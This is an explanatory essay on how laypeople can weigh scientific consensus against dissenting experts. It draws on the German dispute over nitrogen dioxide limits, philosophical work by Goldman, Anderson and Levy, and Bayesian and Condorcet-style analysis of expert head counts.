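# Weighing scientific consensus against minority expert opinion

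## What an expert, a consensus and a dissenter are

Scientific consensus is agreement among a large majority of the experts on a question, and it is rarely complete. On many questions of practical importance, a few qualified people reject what most of their colleagues believe. People who lack the training to check the evidence still have to decide whom to believe and what to do. Most specialists may tell a patient that an operation helps, while two professors say it does not. An official may have to defend a regulation that a hundred doctors have denounced. How much weight each side deserves is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, and much of the evidence on it comes from medicine and the history of science.

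Germany had a dispute of this sort in the winter of 2018–19. In December the German Society for Pneumology and Respiratory Medicine, a professional body of lung doctors, called for lower legal limits on air pollutants. In January Dieter Köhler, a former head of the society, replied with a paper denying that the existing limits on nitrogen oxides and particulate matter (fine airborne dust) had any scientific justification. According to DW's *Is nitrogen oxide really that dangerous?* (2019), he made three main arguments. First, he argued that people in places with dirtier air may also smoke more, exercise less or get worse medical care, so the extra deaths epidemiologists find there need not come from the air. Second, he said that every poison has a threshold dose. Third, he said that lung doctors see people die of smoking every day, but never of nitrogen oxides.

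Of the 3,800 lung specialists asked to sign Köhler's paper, 112 did, according to DW's *German lung doctors admit to mistakes in study* (2019). Andreas Scheuer, the transport minister, then asked the European Commission to review the limits. German cities were considering bans on diesel cars at the time.

### Who counts as an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert in a field as someone who has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. He adds an absolute threshold, because someone who avoids a few popular errors in a subject where everybody is badly mistaken is still no expert. He also requires experts to be able to find true answers to new questions. People can have the reputation of an expert without the knowledge.

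Goldman then divides a field's questions into two kinds. Primary questions are the ones researchers want to answer, such as whether nitrogen dioxide at the legal limit makes people ill. Secondary questions are about the state of the evidence: which studies exist, how good they are, and what the leading researchers think of them. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both. An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and the debate but may be largely wrong about the primary questions.

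Someone who wants the truth needs experts in the strong sense, but they are hard to identify because whether a person qualifies depends partly on who is right. Outsiders can more easily check whether someone is an expert in the weak sense, since people who work on a question usually publish on it. A person can be wrong on one point and still be an expert in the strong sense, so a dissenter and the colleagues who disagree may all be experts.

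Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts*, objects that someone can have many true beliefs about a field without being an expert in it. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend and can quickly get an answer to any question. Max can produce more true mathematical beliefs than nearly anybody, but he is no mathematician. (Goldman's demand for skill may not exclude Max, since Goldman lets experts use external sources of data.) Grundmann therefore defines an expert as someone who has more of the evidence in a field than most people, reasons from it better than they do, and is competent enough as a result. A layperson does no worse by asking Max than by asking the mathematician, but if a hundred people like Max all rely on the same friend, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the mathematician's answer alone.

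Expertise is also narrow, which Grundmann illustrates with the German dispute. On 27 January 2019 two professors, Köhler and the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann, debated on a television talk show. Köhler was quick-witted and had common sense on his side, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited countless studies. But Wichmann did research on the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides, and Köhler, a hospital director who had written a textbook of lung medicine, had done none. Köhler was a credentialed dissenter, meaning a person with recognised scientific qualifications who rejects a consensus, whether or not the qualifications are in the field at issue.

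A layperson (Goldman writes "novice") is anyone who cannot judge the disputed question from the evidence itself. That includes scientists from other fields, and it may include many lung doctors when the question is how to separate one pollutant's effects from another's. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a layperson can still use, including the experts' track records and their interests in the outcome.

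### Agreement in a field and agreement on a panel

In *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, Finnur Dellsén sets no percentage at which agreement becomes consensus. A 51 to 49 split is plainly not a consensus, but requiring 100 per cent agreement would rule out cases that people rightly call a consensus, such as the reported 97 per cent agreement that humans are warming the climate. Unanimity is agreement among all the relevant experts. Dissent is disagreement with a consensus, so it can exist alongside consensus but not unanimity. A minority view is a claim that only a small share of the relevant experts hold.

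Experts can also agree about how sure to be. Roughly, Dellsén defines this kind of consensus as a high enough proportion of the experts having a confidence within a small margin *ε* of some number *c*. If nine in ten specialists are between 65 and 75 per cent sure that a drug works, *c* is 70 per cent and *ε* is 5 points. They agree closely, but a patient who hears only that "the experts agree it works" will be far too sure.

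The 112 signatures are a poor measure of any of this. They are 3 per cent of the doctors who received the paper, but a doctor who did not sign may have rejected Köhler's view, had no opinion, or thrown it away unread. The relevant experts also included epidemiologists and toxicologists as well as lung doctors.

A consensus statement is different again. It is a document in which a convened panel declares what experts agree on, and somebody chooses the panel and sets its question. At the end of January 2019, Chancellor Angela Merkel asked the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, to advise on air pollution limits. According to the Leopoldina's *Limit values for air pollution*, its working group drew on medicine, toxicology, epidemiology, law, economics, sociology and materials science. That mix is sensible for advising a chancellor, but the group was not a sample of the people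 who study nitrogen dioxide.

Leopoldina's *Clean air* (2019) concluded that nitrogen dioxide can trigger asthma attacks and, over the long term, cause respiratory disease. It judged particulate matter far more dangerous and saw no urgent need to lower the nitrogen dioxide limit. The German lung society had called for lower limits four months earlier, and the European Respiratory Society (2019) had pointed to recent studies that found harm even below the World Health Organization's guideline values. All three bodies accepted the harm as established. The German lung society and Leopoldina disagreed about what to do, and Leopoldina's group had weighed the expected benefits against the costs to society.

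A panel's advice can also change when its members change, whether or not the field's view has changed. The US vaccine advisory committee recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all newborns until late 2025, when a newly constituted committee replaced that advice with case-by-case decisions (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence*). A federal judge temporarily blocked the change in March 2026.

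### Evidence about the judges

Instead of the studies, a layperson has evidence about the people who read them. This is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable the judges are rather than about the disputed question itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* introduces it with a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that at her altitude, where thin air impairs reasoning, pilots get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude is evidence about her reasoning, not about the fuel. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition of higher-order evidence, and some deny that Aisha should become less confident about the fuel. This second dispute matters most to experts who have worked through the evidence themselves, because laypeople have no calculation of their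 own to defend.

Daniel Whiting points out in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* that some facts are both kinds of evidence at once. Köhler's arithmetic is an example. He had argued that a non-smoker breathing air at the legal limit for 80 years takes in about as much nitrogen oxide as a smoker does in several months, so if the limits made sense, smokers would be dying within months. In February 2019 the newspaper *taz* found mistakes in the figures, and Köhler admitted them. The corrected period was 6 to 32 years of smoking. He maintained that his central claim still held, but the correction removed his most vivid argument and gave people a reason to trust his other calculations less. Euronews (2019) quoted him as explaining that he did practically everything by himself, which suggests that the other 111 signatories had not checked the sums.

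How far should evidence like this move anyone? The standard measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Goldman uses it to measure what an expert's agreement is worth. Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for updating:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an official initially gives Köhler a one in four chance of being right about the limits, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. The probabilities in the table are invented, but the same arithmetic works with other values.

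| What the official learns | Probability if Köhler is right | Probability if he is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Chance that he is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least a hundred lung specialists signed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| About a hundred signed, out of 3,800 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

Both rows describe the same event. The first only slightly raises the official's confidence that the limits are unjustified, because in a large profession somebody can probably find a hundred signatures for a mistaken claim. The second lowers that confidence, because one would expect a lot more than a hundred lung specialists to sign if the limits really had no justification.

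The result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. If busy doctors ignore petitions they agree with, a low count is less surprising if Köhler is right. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 makes the ratio 2/3, which gives him an 18 per cent chance. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Multiplying in a second expert's opinion the same way is valid only if that opinion is conditionally independent of the first, meaning that the two are linked only because both depend on the truth.

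### Believing, acting and supporting research

Suppose the official settles on a 10 per cent chance that a few dissenters are right about some danger. The right action depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If the danger would cost 50 million euros, a precaution that removes it is worth up to 5 million on average. A town that thinks the dissenters are probably wrong would still be sensible to pay 1 million for the precaution, but should decline at 20 million.

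Air pollution policy has this structure even without the dissenters. The Leopoldina's group found no precise line between harmful and harmless concentrations of either pollutant. Legislators still have to set a limit, and in Europe they do so on the precautionary principle, which aims to prevent potential dangers without waiting for a final answer. People could also reject Köhler's science and share his allies' dislike of diesel bans. The same group judged that isolated driving bans do little for health because they divert traffic into other streets.

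Which research to support is a third question, and a view can merit research even if it does badly on the other two. The lung society wanted stricter limits, yet it joined two other associations in welcoming Köhler's paper as "an impetus for necessary research activities". Dellsén reports that the philosophers Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt defend this attitude on the grounds that disagreement leads scientists to gather more evidence and re-examine their assumptions. He also distinguishes believing a theory from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some purpose, such as deriving predictions to test. A scientist can accept a theory for research while thinking it unlikely to be true.

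Politicians treated the questions as one. When the errors came out, Scheuer's ministry said that Köhler's group had given the scientific debate an "impetus". That might justify a research grant, but Scheuer had used the paper to ask for a review of the law. The Commission refused because research had repeatedly shown harm, member states had a legal duty to meet the limits they had agreed, and a reassessment was already under way, according to Clean Energy Wire's *EU rebuffs German call for more lax NOx limits*. A 2024 directive instead halves the annual nitrogen dioxide limit for 2030, from 40 to 20 micrograms per cubic metre, according to the European Parliament's *Ambient air quality and cleaner air for Europe. Recast*.

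### What "contested" adds

Some views are in the minority because most of the field has never examined them. A contested minority view is one that the majority has examined and rejected. The two cases have different likelihood ratios. If specialists have not read a claim, their failure to endorse it is about as probable whether the claim is true or false, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion. Rejection after careful examination is much less probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

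Köhler's view was contested in this sense. His critics answered quickly in January 2019, but that need not suggest prejudice, because his objections were not new. He had published the case against the epidemiological studies in a medical journal the previous September. A month before his paper, the lung society had conceded that traffic emits mixtures of pollutants and that epidemiology alone may be unable to separate their effects, but it still wanted lower limits. The Leopoldina's group made a similar concession about nitrogen dioxide and considered whether there was a safe threshold. There was also an answer to the comparison with smokers, which is that the effects of a short, heavy exposure are no guide to those of a long, light one.

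Examination is not always fair, though. Goldman warns that a whole discipline can share a bias, which a layperson will have trouble detecting because the other experts they might consult would share it.

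## How a layperson can choose between experts who disagree

The philosopher John Hardwig held that laypeople rely on experts blindly because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman wrote his 2001 paper partly in reply. He grants that a patient lacks a surgeon's reasons for recommending an operation, but says the patient may have reasons to think that this surgeon's grounds are better than those of a surgeon who advises against it. The five sources of evidence may supply such reasons.

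### What a layperson can check

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a layperson can find out whether it is true, and esoteric if not. When two experts argue in public, most of their premises are esoteric, and so is the question of how well those premises support the conclusion. But a layperson can still see whether each expert answers the other's points. If one answers them all and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Speed and fluency are much worse signs, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. In the German television debate, Köhler was the quicker speaker, but Wichmann had done the research. A written exchange is probably better evidence than a live one, because a slow expert has time to reply.

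A layperson can also ask which side other experts take. Goldman warns that a guru's disciples add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Experts don't have to work in isolation for their agreement to count, though. If someone listens to a colleague's case, thinks of objections the colleague missed and finds that they fail, their agreement is evidence because they could have ended up disagreeing. But a layperson usually sees only how many experts are on each side, not how each one reached an opinion.

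Degrees, posts and prizes are easy to look up. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the field's methods and accept the examiners' own basic claims. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field that grants it. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt, although the profession valued credentials highly.

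Financial interests are often easy to check too. In 1999 Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. As Goldman reports, 38 per cent of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug company sponsors. Suppose both groups covered equally good drugs and the nonprofit analyses were right. Then out of every 100 drugs, 38 deserve an unfavourable report and the company analyses give one to only 5. Even if those 5 all deserve it, 33 of the 38 bad drugs escape. A company report that is not unfavourable then has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (33/38), or about 1.15, in the drug's favour, which is hardly evidence at all. An unfavourable report from a company would be strong evidence, because it goes against the sponsor's interest. (The supposition may be wrong. If companies mostly pay for analyses of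 drugs they already expect to do well, part of the gap is not bias.)

Looking at experts' interests helps a layperson less when both sides have something to gain, or when a whole field does. Goldman imagines a research community that habitually exaggerates the strength of its findings to outsiders because it competes with neighbouring fields for money.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. A layperson can check some of an expert's past answers because the same statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can judge it) at another. In 2000, for example, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. If an astronomer makes many such forecasts and they keep coming true, a layperson who knows no astronomy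 can conclude that the astronomer has special knowledge. Similarly, an untrained person can see whether a doctor's patient recovers or a mechanic's repair works.

Getting the right answer is stronger evidence of expertise when a question has a great many possible answers, because a lucky guess is unlikely. Nobody lands a spacecraft on the moon by guessing. Yes-or-no forecasts are weaker evidence. Someone who tosses a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten of them right, so if a thousand pundits only guess, the odds are better than even that at least one will have a perfect record, and pundits with perfect records get invited back.

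Track records can also support some of the other evidence. If a few experts have proved themselves, the people they train and vouch for probably know similar things, which makes credentials and head counts more trustworthy. But jurors cannot research a witness's past cases, and many disputed questions are never settled by an event as easy to observe as an eclipse. For example, no one can tell by watching a patient die whether nitrogen dioxide was the cause.

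### A procedure for voters

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, set out steps that people with a high school education and access to the web could use to judge scientific claims. Modern laws depend on science that most voters cannot assess, and she thought democracy could survive this if voters can judge whom to trust. A voter first checks whether the people making a claim have the relevant expertise, are honest, and respond to criticism, and then checks whether the trustworthy experts agree.

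For expertise she gives a ladder, from lowest to highest:

1. Laypeople.
2. People with a science degree, or a professional degree in a distant applied field.
3. Scientists with a doctorate in another field.
4. Scientists from another field with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics.
5. Scientists with a doctorate in the field.
6. Scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in it.
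7. Scientists whose findings other experts in the field build on.
8. Leaders of the field.

The weight of a person's testimony rises at each rung, and steeply from the sixth.

Signs of dishonesty include payments from someone with a stake in the claim, faked data and quotations out of context. The check on responsiveness makes Goldman's point about the pattern of an argument easier to apply. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution, claiming that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils running from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, with the hind limbs shrinking and the nostrils moving to the top of the head. The denier repeats the original claim. A layperson who has never seen a fossil can tell that this is no answer. If the denier had said that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but he would have been responding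 to the evidence. The check works only where the two sides have verifiably engaged with each other, because scientists cannot answer every theory that anyone proposes.

A layperson can check whether experts agree by looking for surveys of the published research, surveys of the experts, and statements by leading scientific bodies. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms, and then to accept it even if a handful of scientists dissent and a few in the majority have made mistakes.

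She tried the steps on climate change in April 2010, using only Google and Wikipedia. In a few clicks, and without needing to know any climate science, she found an account of the Oregon Petition, whose organisers claimed 31,072 signatures against the scientific consensus. Only 3,697 of the signers claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science, and 1,400 claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 signers who claimed such doctorates and found one active researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign.

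Climate change is an easy case, however. Michael Fuerstein objected that a similar search on supply-side economics turns up a lot of technical terms and no clear reports of consensus. Anderson blames this on a shortage of accessible sources. The cause could also be disagreement among economists, in which case her procedure would still sensibly lead a layperson to suspend judgement.

### Famous scientists outside their field

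Many well-known dissenters are on the third rung of this ladder for the question at issue, though they may be on the eighth for another. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls what they do epistemic trespassing, which is when an expert in one field passes judgement on questions in another. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, adds that the judgement has to rest on the expert's own assessment, so a physicist who tells people what climate scientists have found is not trespassing but passing on testimony.

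Trespassers lack much of the field's evidence and training. They may also be unable to tell how much they lack, since knowing whom to defer to in a field takes knowledge of that field. Ballantyne accepts that skills sometimes carry over, and outsiders sometimes make important contributions. Levy thinks an outsider can even be more reliable than the insiders if the field is corrupt, but he would want clear signs of corruption, such as a bad track record across the field.

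One of Levy's examples is Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the people manufacturing doubt about climate science. His presidency was good evidence that he was an able physicist, but a distinguished career in physics does little to raise the likelihood ratio of his verdict on climate science. There are also thousands of eminent scientists, so a few will probably reject almost any consensus outside their own field, and those few are the ones the public hears about.

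An outsider's argument can still have merit. A statistician who finds a statistical error in a drug trial has the relevant expertise, and specialists can check the error. But once specialists have examined an outsider's argument and rejected it, the outsider's fame is no reason to reopen the question. Outsiders' support for the majority view should be discounted too. A Nobel laureate in chemistry who signs a letter defending climate science adds almost nothing to the case for it.

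An expert's qualifications are harder to judge when their field is close to the one in dispute. Opponents of covid vaccines cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology, the basis of several of those vaccines. It may take an expert to say how far such work would qualify someone to judge whether the vaccines are safe.

### Moving trust from one source to another

Levy uses this difficulty against Goldman and Anderson. If trained scientists are unreliable outside their own field, laypeople must be at least as unreliable. He argues that choosing between experts forces laypeople to answer questions in the experts' field.

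Agreement among experts can be hard for a layperson to interpret. Dissenters often admit that most experts disagree with them but blame groupthink. To assess that charge, a layperson has to know how much scientists in the field should rely on one another. Some reliance is healthy. For example, a biologist with no special knowledge of evolutionary theory is right to accept evolution partly on trust. Interests are also hard to weigh. Critics point out that climate scientists depend on grants, and a layperson cannot easily show that grants distort research less than oil money does. Even track records can be unclear, because laypeople can hardly judge experts' predictions when experts cannot agree on what happened. After the 2008 recession, one study estimated at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another estimated more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD's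 member countries. Yet there is also evidence that total mortality falls during recessions.

Levy uses "criteria" to mean Goldman's sources of evidence and later versions of them. He thinks that everybody applies these criteria, starting from whatever they already trust. People who trust universities and national academies extend that trust to the experts these bodies endorse, and people who trust a dissident network do the same with its experts. The criteria therefore move trust from one source to another, but they cannot show which group was right to trust the sources it started with.

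An experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, which Anderson herself describes, supports him. They showed participants the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science, and varied what the authors said about the climate risk. The table gives the share of participants who agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

| Participants' values | Author says the risk is high | Author says the risk is low |
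| --- | --- | --- |
| Egalitarian and communitarian | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 23% | 86% |

The credentials were equally good in both columns, so the participants were partly judging the experts by their conclusions.

A defender of the criteria could reply that people don't have to rely on anyone else's judgment to trust astronomers, because people on every side of every other dispute can see the eclipse. Levy answers that disputes tend not to last where records are this plain. That seems right, but if universities and journals have a good record on questions anyone can check, that is still some reason to trust them on a question that nobody outside can check yet. The reason gets weaker the further the disputed field is from the successful ones.

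Some checks also need very little expertise. Anyone can see whether a person has repeated a claim without answering the reply to it, or whether the signatories of a petition work in the field. A layperson can even look for evidence that journals suppress dissent. Anderson points out that if editors were rejecting sound papers that dispute climate change, their authors could publish them with the referees' comments and their own answers. They had not done so when she wrote.

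Levy also sets a high standard by asking whether the criteria can show who is trusting well in a long dispute, where sophisticated people are working to make each side look equally good. Someone who only wants better odds can use a much weaker test. A check that favours the right side seven times in ten raises an even chance of choosing correctly to 70 per cent, whether or not the other side uses it badly. Levy accepts that extending trust adds some value and that people sometimes benefit from a reminder to look at credentials or funding. But he denies that such reminders can help people who trust the wrong sources to begin with, and the Kahan result suggests that he is right about many of them. He proposes changing people's surroundings instead, much as trade associations and regulation developed when buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller.

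### People who grant the consensus and distrust it

Cormick and Edelsztein (2026), in *Scratching where it doesn't itch*, published in the philosophy journal *Daimon*, find a related gap in Anderson's procedure. The procedure is suited to countering what historians call the tobacco strategy, in which cigarette companies, and later the opponents of climate science, told the public that scientists disagreed. They thereby conceded that a consensus would count for something if it existed, so showing people the consensus answers them. Flat-Earthers and many opponents of vaccines already agree that the consensus exists but think it is the product of a conspiracy. Flat-Earthers also reject reliance on experts altogether and tell people to trust their own eyes.

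Cormick and Edelsztein studied more than 600 Twitter posts from 2020 to 2022 by the Argentine, Peruvian and Chilean branches of Doctors for the Truth, a group that opposed covid vaccines. Among the posts that appealed to experts, 76 per cent in Argentina, 82 per cent in Peru and 64 per cent in Chile cited people with relevant qualifications. Unlike the Oregon Petition, most of these appeals would have passed a voter's check for relevant degrees alone. Some dissenters even gain from failing the checks. Andrew Wakefield, whose fraudulent 1998 paper linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, scores badly on honesty and responsiveness, but his admirers see him as a brave man cast out by the establishment.

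The percentages are less damaging to Anderson than they look. Cormick and Edelsztein counted qualifications in areas such as medicine and chemistry as relevant, which is generous for a question about vaccine safety. They place the specialists at the fifth rung or above, whereas Anderson gives most weight to people from the sixth up. They also concede that some of these specialists went to the public without submitting their claims to peer review. So the procedure does seem to give the right verdict on Doctors for the Truth, but it cannot persuade someone who thinks the whole field is corrupt, because every rung is a position within that field. Such a person needs some reason to believe that the experts agree because of the evidence.

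### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller calls a consensus knowledge-based if the best explanation of the agreement is that the experts know the answer. The rival explanations are luck, shared bias, shared misleading evidence, and agreement for show. His example of agreement for show is a 1956 report on atomic radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who drafted it hid serious disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would claim the subject if the geneticists looked divided.

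He proposes three conditions that together make the rival explanations unlikely. Each is a matter of degree.

The experts must share standards, so that they use terms and judge evidence in the same way. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality still use the same mathematics, so their consensus covers the theory's predictions but not its interpretation. The evidence must also appear to converge, with different methods supporting the same conclusion and nobody ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence. And the group must be socially diverse, with members who differ in background, interests and funding.

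Miller illustrates the need for diversity with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer (the real consensus is that it does). The example can be extended to test all the conditions. Suppose the researchers all say "no extra risk", but some mean an occasional evening in a smoky restaurant and others mean thirty years of marriage to a smoker. They have not agreed on anything, so the consensus fails on shared standards. Now suppose they all mean thirty years of marriage to a smoker and agree on how large a study has to be. Epidemiologists find no significant link with cancer, and chemists find that smoke becomes less carcinogenic in open air. The evidence appears to converge, and a layperson would have good reason to believe the result.

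If it emerges that tobacco companies paid for all the studies behind a consensus, directly or through others, their money explains the agreement at least as well as knowledge does, even though the studies themselves haven't changed. Tobacco money would be a poor explanation, and the consensus would regain most of its weight, if publicly funded researchers had reached the same result, non-smokers as well as smokers.

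A layperson can often look up who paid for a study. It is much harder to find out whether anyone is suppressing contrary evidence, which is usually what the dissenters allege, so Levy's objection applies here too. Diversity among the people who agree doesn't guarantee that they are right either, because different pressures can push people towards the same opinion. In a later survey, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller notes that the leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most basic doctrines and yet all reject homosexuality, which is no evidence that they are right.

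The philosopher Jacob Stegenga doubts that diversity is needed at all. He thinks it is enough if the experts consider all the available evidence, assess it by several relevant criteria and use methods that limit how freely each of them can interpret it. He also thinks too much diversity makes that last requirement harder to meet. He may be right about what makes a consensus sound, but diversity may still be the more useful sign for laypeople, because they can seldom inspect an expert group's methods and can sometimes see who belongs to it.

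Of the conditions for trusting a consensus, diversity among its members is the most useful against claims of conspiracy. A plot to hide the dangers of a vaccine would have to include health agencies of rival governments, as well as researchers who would become famous by exposing it. The more the members' interests differ, the less a shared interest can explain their agreement.

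## What the number of experts on each side proves

A layperson can often learn little about a dispute beyond how many experts are on each side. The oldest argument for going with the larger number is a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet put forward in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Members vote independently, and each has the same probability *p* of choosing the right answer. If *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

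Suppose each expert is right 70 per cent of the time. A majority vote among three of them is right 78 per cent of the time, among eleven 92 per cent, and among 101 more than 99.99 per cent. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding experts makes the majority less likely to be right. A majority vote among three is then right 35 per cent of the time, and among 101 about 2 per cent.

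According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that voters are equally competent, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, that they are independent, and that everyone picks exactly one of two options. Unequal competence often does little harm, since the majority is still more likely to be right than its average member under many mixtures of ability (*Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, 2026). The requirement that each voter be more likely to be right than wrong is more serious, and *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) warns against applying the theorem without specific evidence that the voters are competent. Experts' track records may supply that evidence, but a good record on ordinary questions does not guarantee competence on a question where the available data mislead nearly everyone.

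The theorem describes a group before it votes, whereas a layperson usually knows the result. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example with 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Their majority is right 94 per cent of the time overall, but only 84 per cent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. If the two answers were equally probable beforehand, only the margin *d* matters:

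odds that the majority is right = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*d*

If experts judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, each expert in favour of a claim multiplies its odds by 7/3 and each expert against divides them by 7/3, so opposing votes cancel. A split of nine to three leaves six votes, so if the claim started at even odds, the odds that the majority is right are (7/3)^6, or about 161 to 1.

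A split of 53 to 47 has the same margin and so gives the same odds. The formula is correct, but the result seems absurd because a hundred independent experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time would almost never split so evenly. Anyone who sees such a vote should conclude that the experts are less reliable on this question, or less independent, than assumed.

### What a second opinion adds

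Scientists read the same journals and often learn from the same teachers, so independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show what happens then. Let X be the event that one expert believes a claim H, and Y the event that another expert believes it. The likelihood ratio for X alone is

P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)

and the likelihood ratio for both opinions together is

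P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the one. So the combined ratio splits into two factors:

[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

The left factor is the ratio for X alone, and the right factor is what Y's agreement adds for someone who already knows X's opinion. The right factor is above 1 only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false.

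The table applies this to an X who is right 70 per cent of the time, with even prior odds.

| How Y reaches an opinion | Chance that Y agrees if H is true | Chance that Y agrees if H is false | What Y's agreement multiplies the odds by | Odds for H from both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies X blindly | 100% | 100% | 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Follows X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong | 80% | 80% | 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
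| Checks X's work, catches half the mistakes and adds none | 100% | 50% | 2 | 4.7 to 1 |
| Works independently and is right 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 5.4 to 1 |

Goldman calls Y in the second row a non-discriminating reflector. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of a student in a logic exam who rolls a die and copies a neighbour's answer unless the die shows six, in which case the student writes the opposite. If the neighbour is good at logic, the student will be right more often than not. But someone who has already seen the neighbour's answer learns from the student's answer only whether the die showed six.

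The third row, also adapted from Barnett, is more encouraging. A colleague who checks X's work for mistakes is worth nearly as much as one who starts afresh. With these numbers, a checker who catches more than 57 per cent of the mistakes is worth more than one who starts afresh.

### Nine followers against three independents

Suppose now that the nine experts in the majority are a leader and eight people who believe whatever the leader believes. The head count is still nine to three, but the nine count as one opinion against three independent ones. The minority therefore leads by two, and the odds that it is right are (7/3)^2, or about 5.4 to 1.

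Most cases lie between these extremes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters *n* correlated ones are worth, judged by how much their share of the vote varies:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between any two votes, which is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who always agree. With γ at 0.25, nine experts are worth three, and no number of experts is worth more than four. (This is only a rough guide to the likelihood ratio, which also depends on whether the experts tend to agree on truths or on falsehoods.)

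A layperson seldom knows whether the experts in a majority just follow someone else's opinion, but even a mild suspicion matters. Suppose nine experts accept a claim and three reject it, and each expert's own judgement is right 70 per cent of the time. The three are certainly independent, but the nine all trained in one laboratory, and there is a one in ten chance that they just repeat its director's opinion. The odds are then about 3.6 to 1 in favour of the minority. Nine independent experts would all accept a true claim only 4 per cent of the time, whereas nine followers always agree, so unanimity among the nine is a strong sign that they are followers. The layperson needs a reason to suspect the group before seeing the votes, though, because any nine people who agree look like a bloc afterwards.

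The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because two people in one field have very often learned from the same third person. He accepts that a layperson can expect scientists to be critical of one another, and so at least partly independent. That may be enough to favor the majority when nearly everyone is on one side. When the numbers are closer, a smaller group that is more reliable and more independent can outweigh a larger one. Goldman says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would still not tell a layperson to believe the creationists.

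### Followers who choose their leader well

The philosopher David Coady objected in 2006 that Goldman's proof holds the probabilities fixed, although a layperson is usually unsure how good an expert is and can learn about it from who chooses to follow that expert. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his example of a weather forecaster. People who rely on her may be good judges of meteorologists even if they are poor meteorologists themselves. If sensible people who know her record trust her forecast, a newcomer has more reason to trust it too.

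Suppose X is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a bluffer, who is right half the time. On average X is right 70 per cent of the time, so X's word gives odds of 2.3 to 1 for the claim, as before. Y knows nothing about the question but can judge people, and follows 80 per cent of real experts and 20 per cent of bluffers. If Y follows X, the chance that X is a real expert rises from 50 to 80 per cent. X's average reliability then rises to 82 per cent, and the odds for the claim rise to about 4.6 to 1.

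Goldman's formula gives the same answer. Bluffers are wrong more often, and Y tends not to follow them, so Y agrees with X 59 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 30 per cent when it is false. Coady is therefore right that many people who copy an answer still add evidence, but they do so because, from the layperson's point of view, they are more likely to copy a true answer than a false one, and so are not non-discriminating reflectors. Barnett adds that the evidence comes from the follower's judgement of the leader, not from the copied answer. If the student who vetted his neighbour had been ill on the day of the exam, his good opinion of her would still be a reason to trust her answer.

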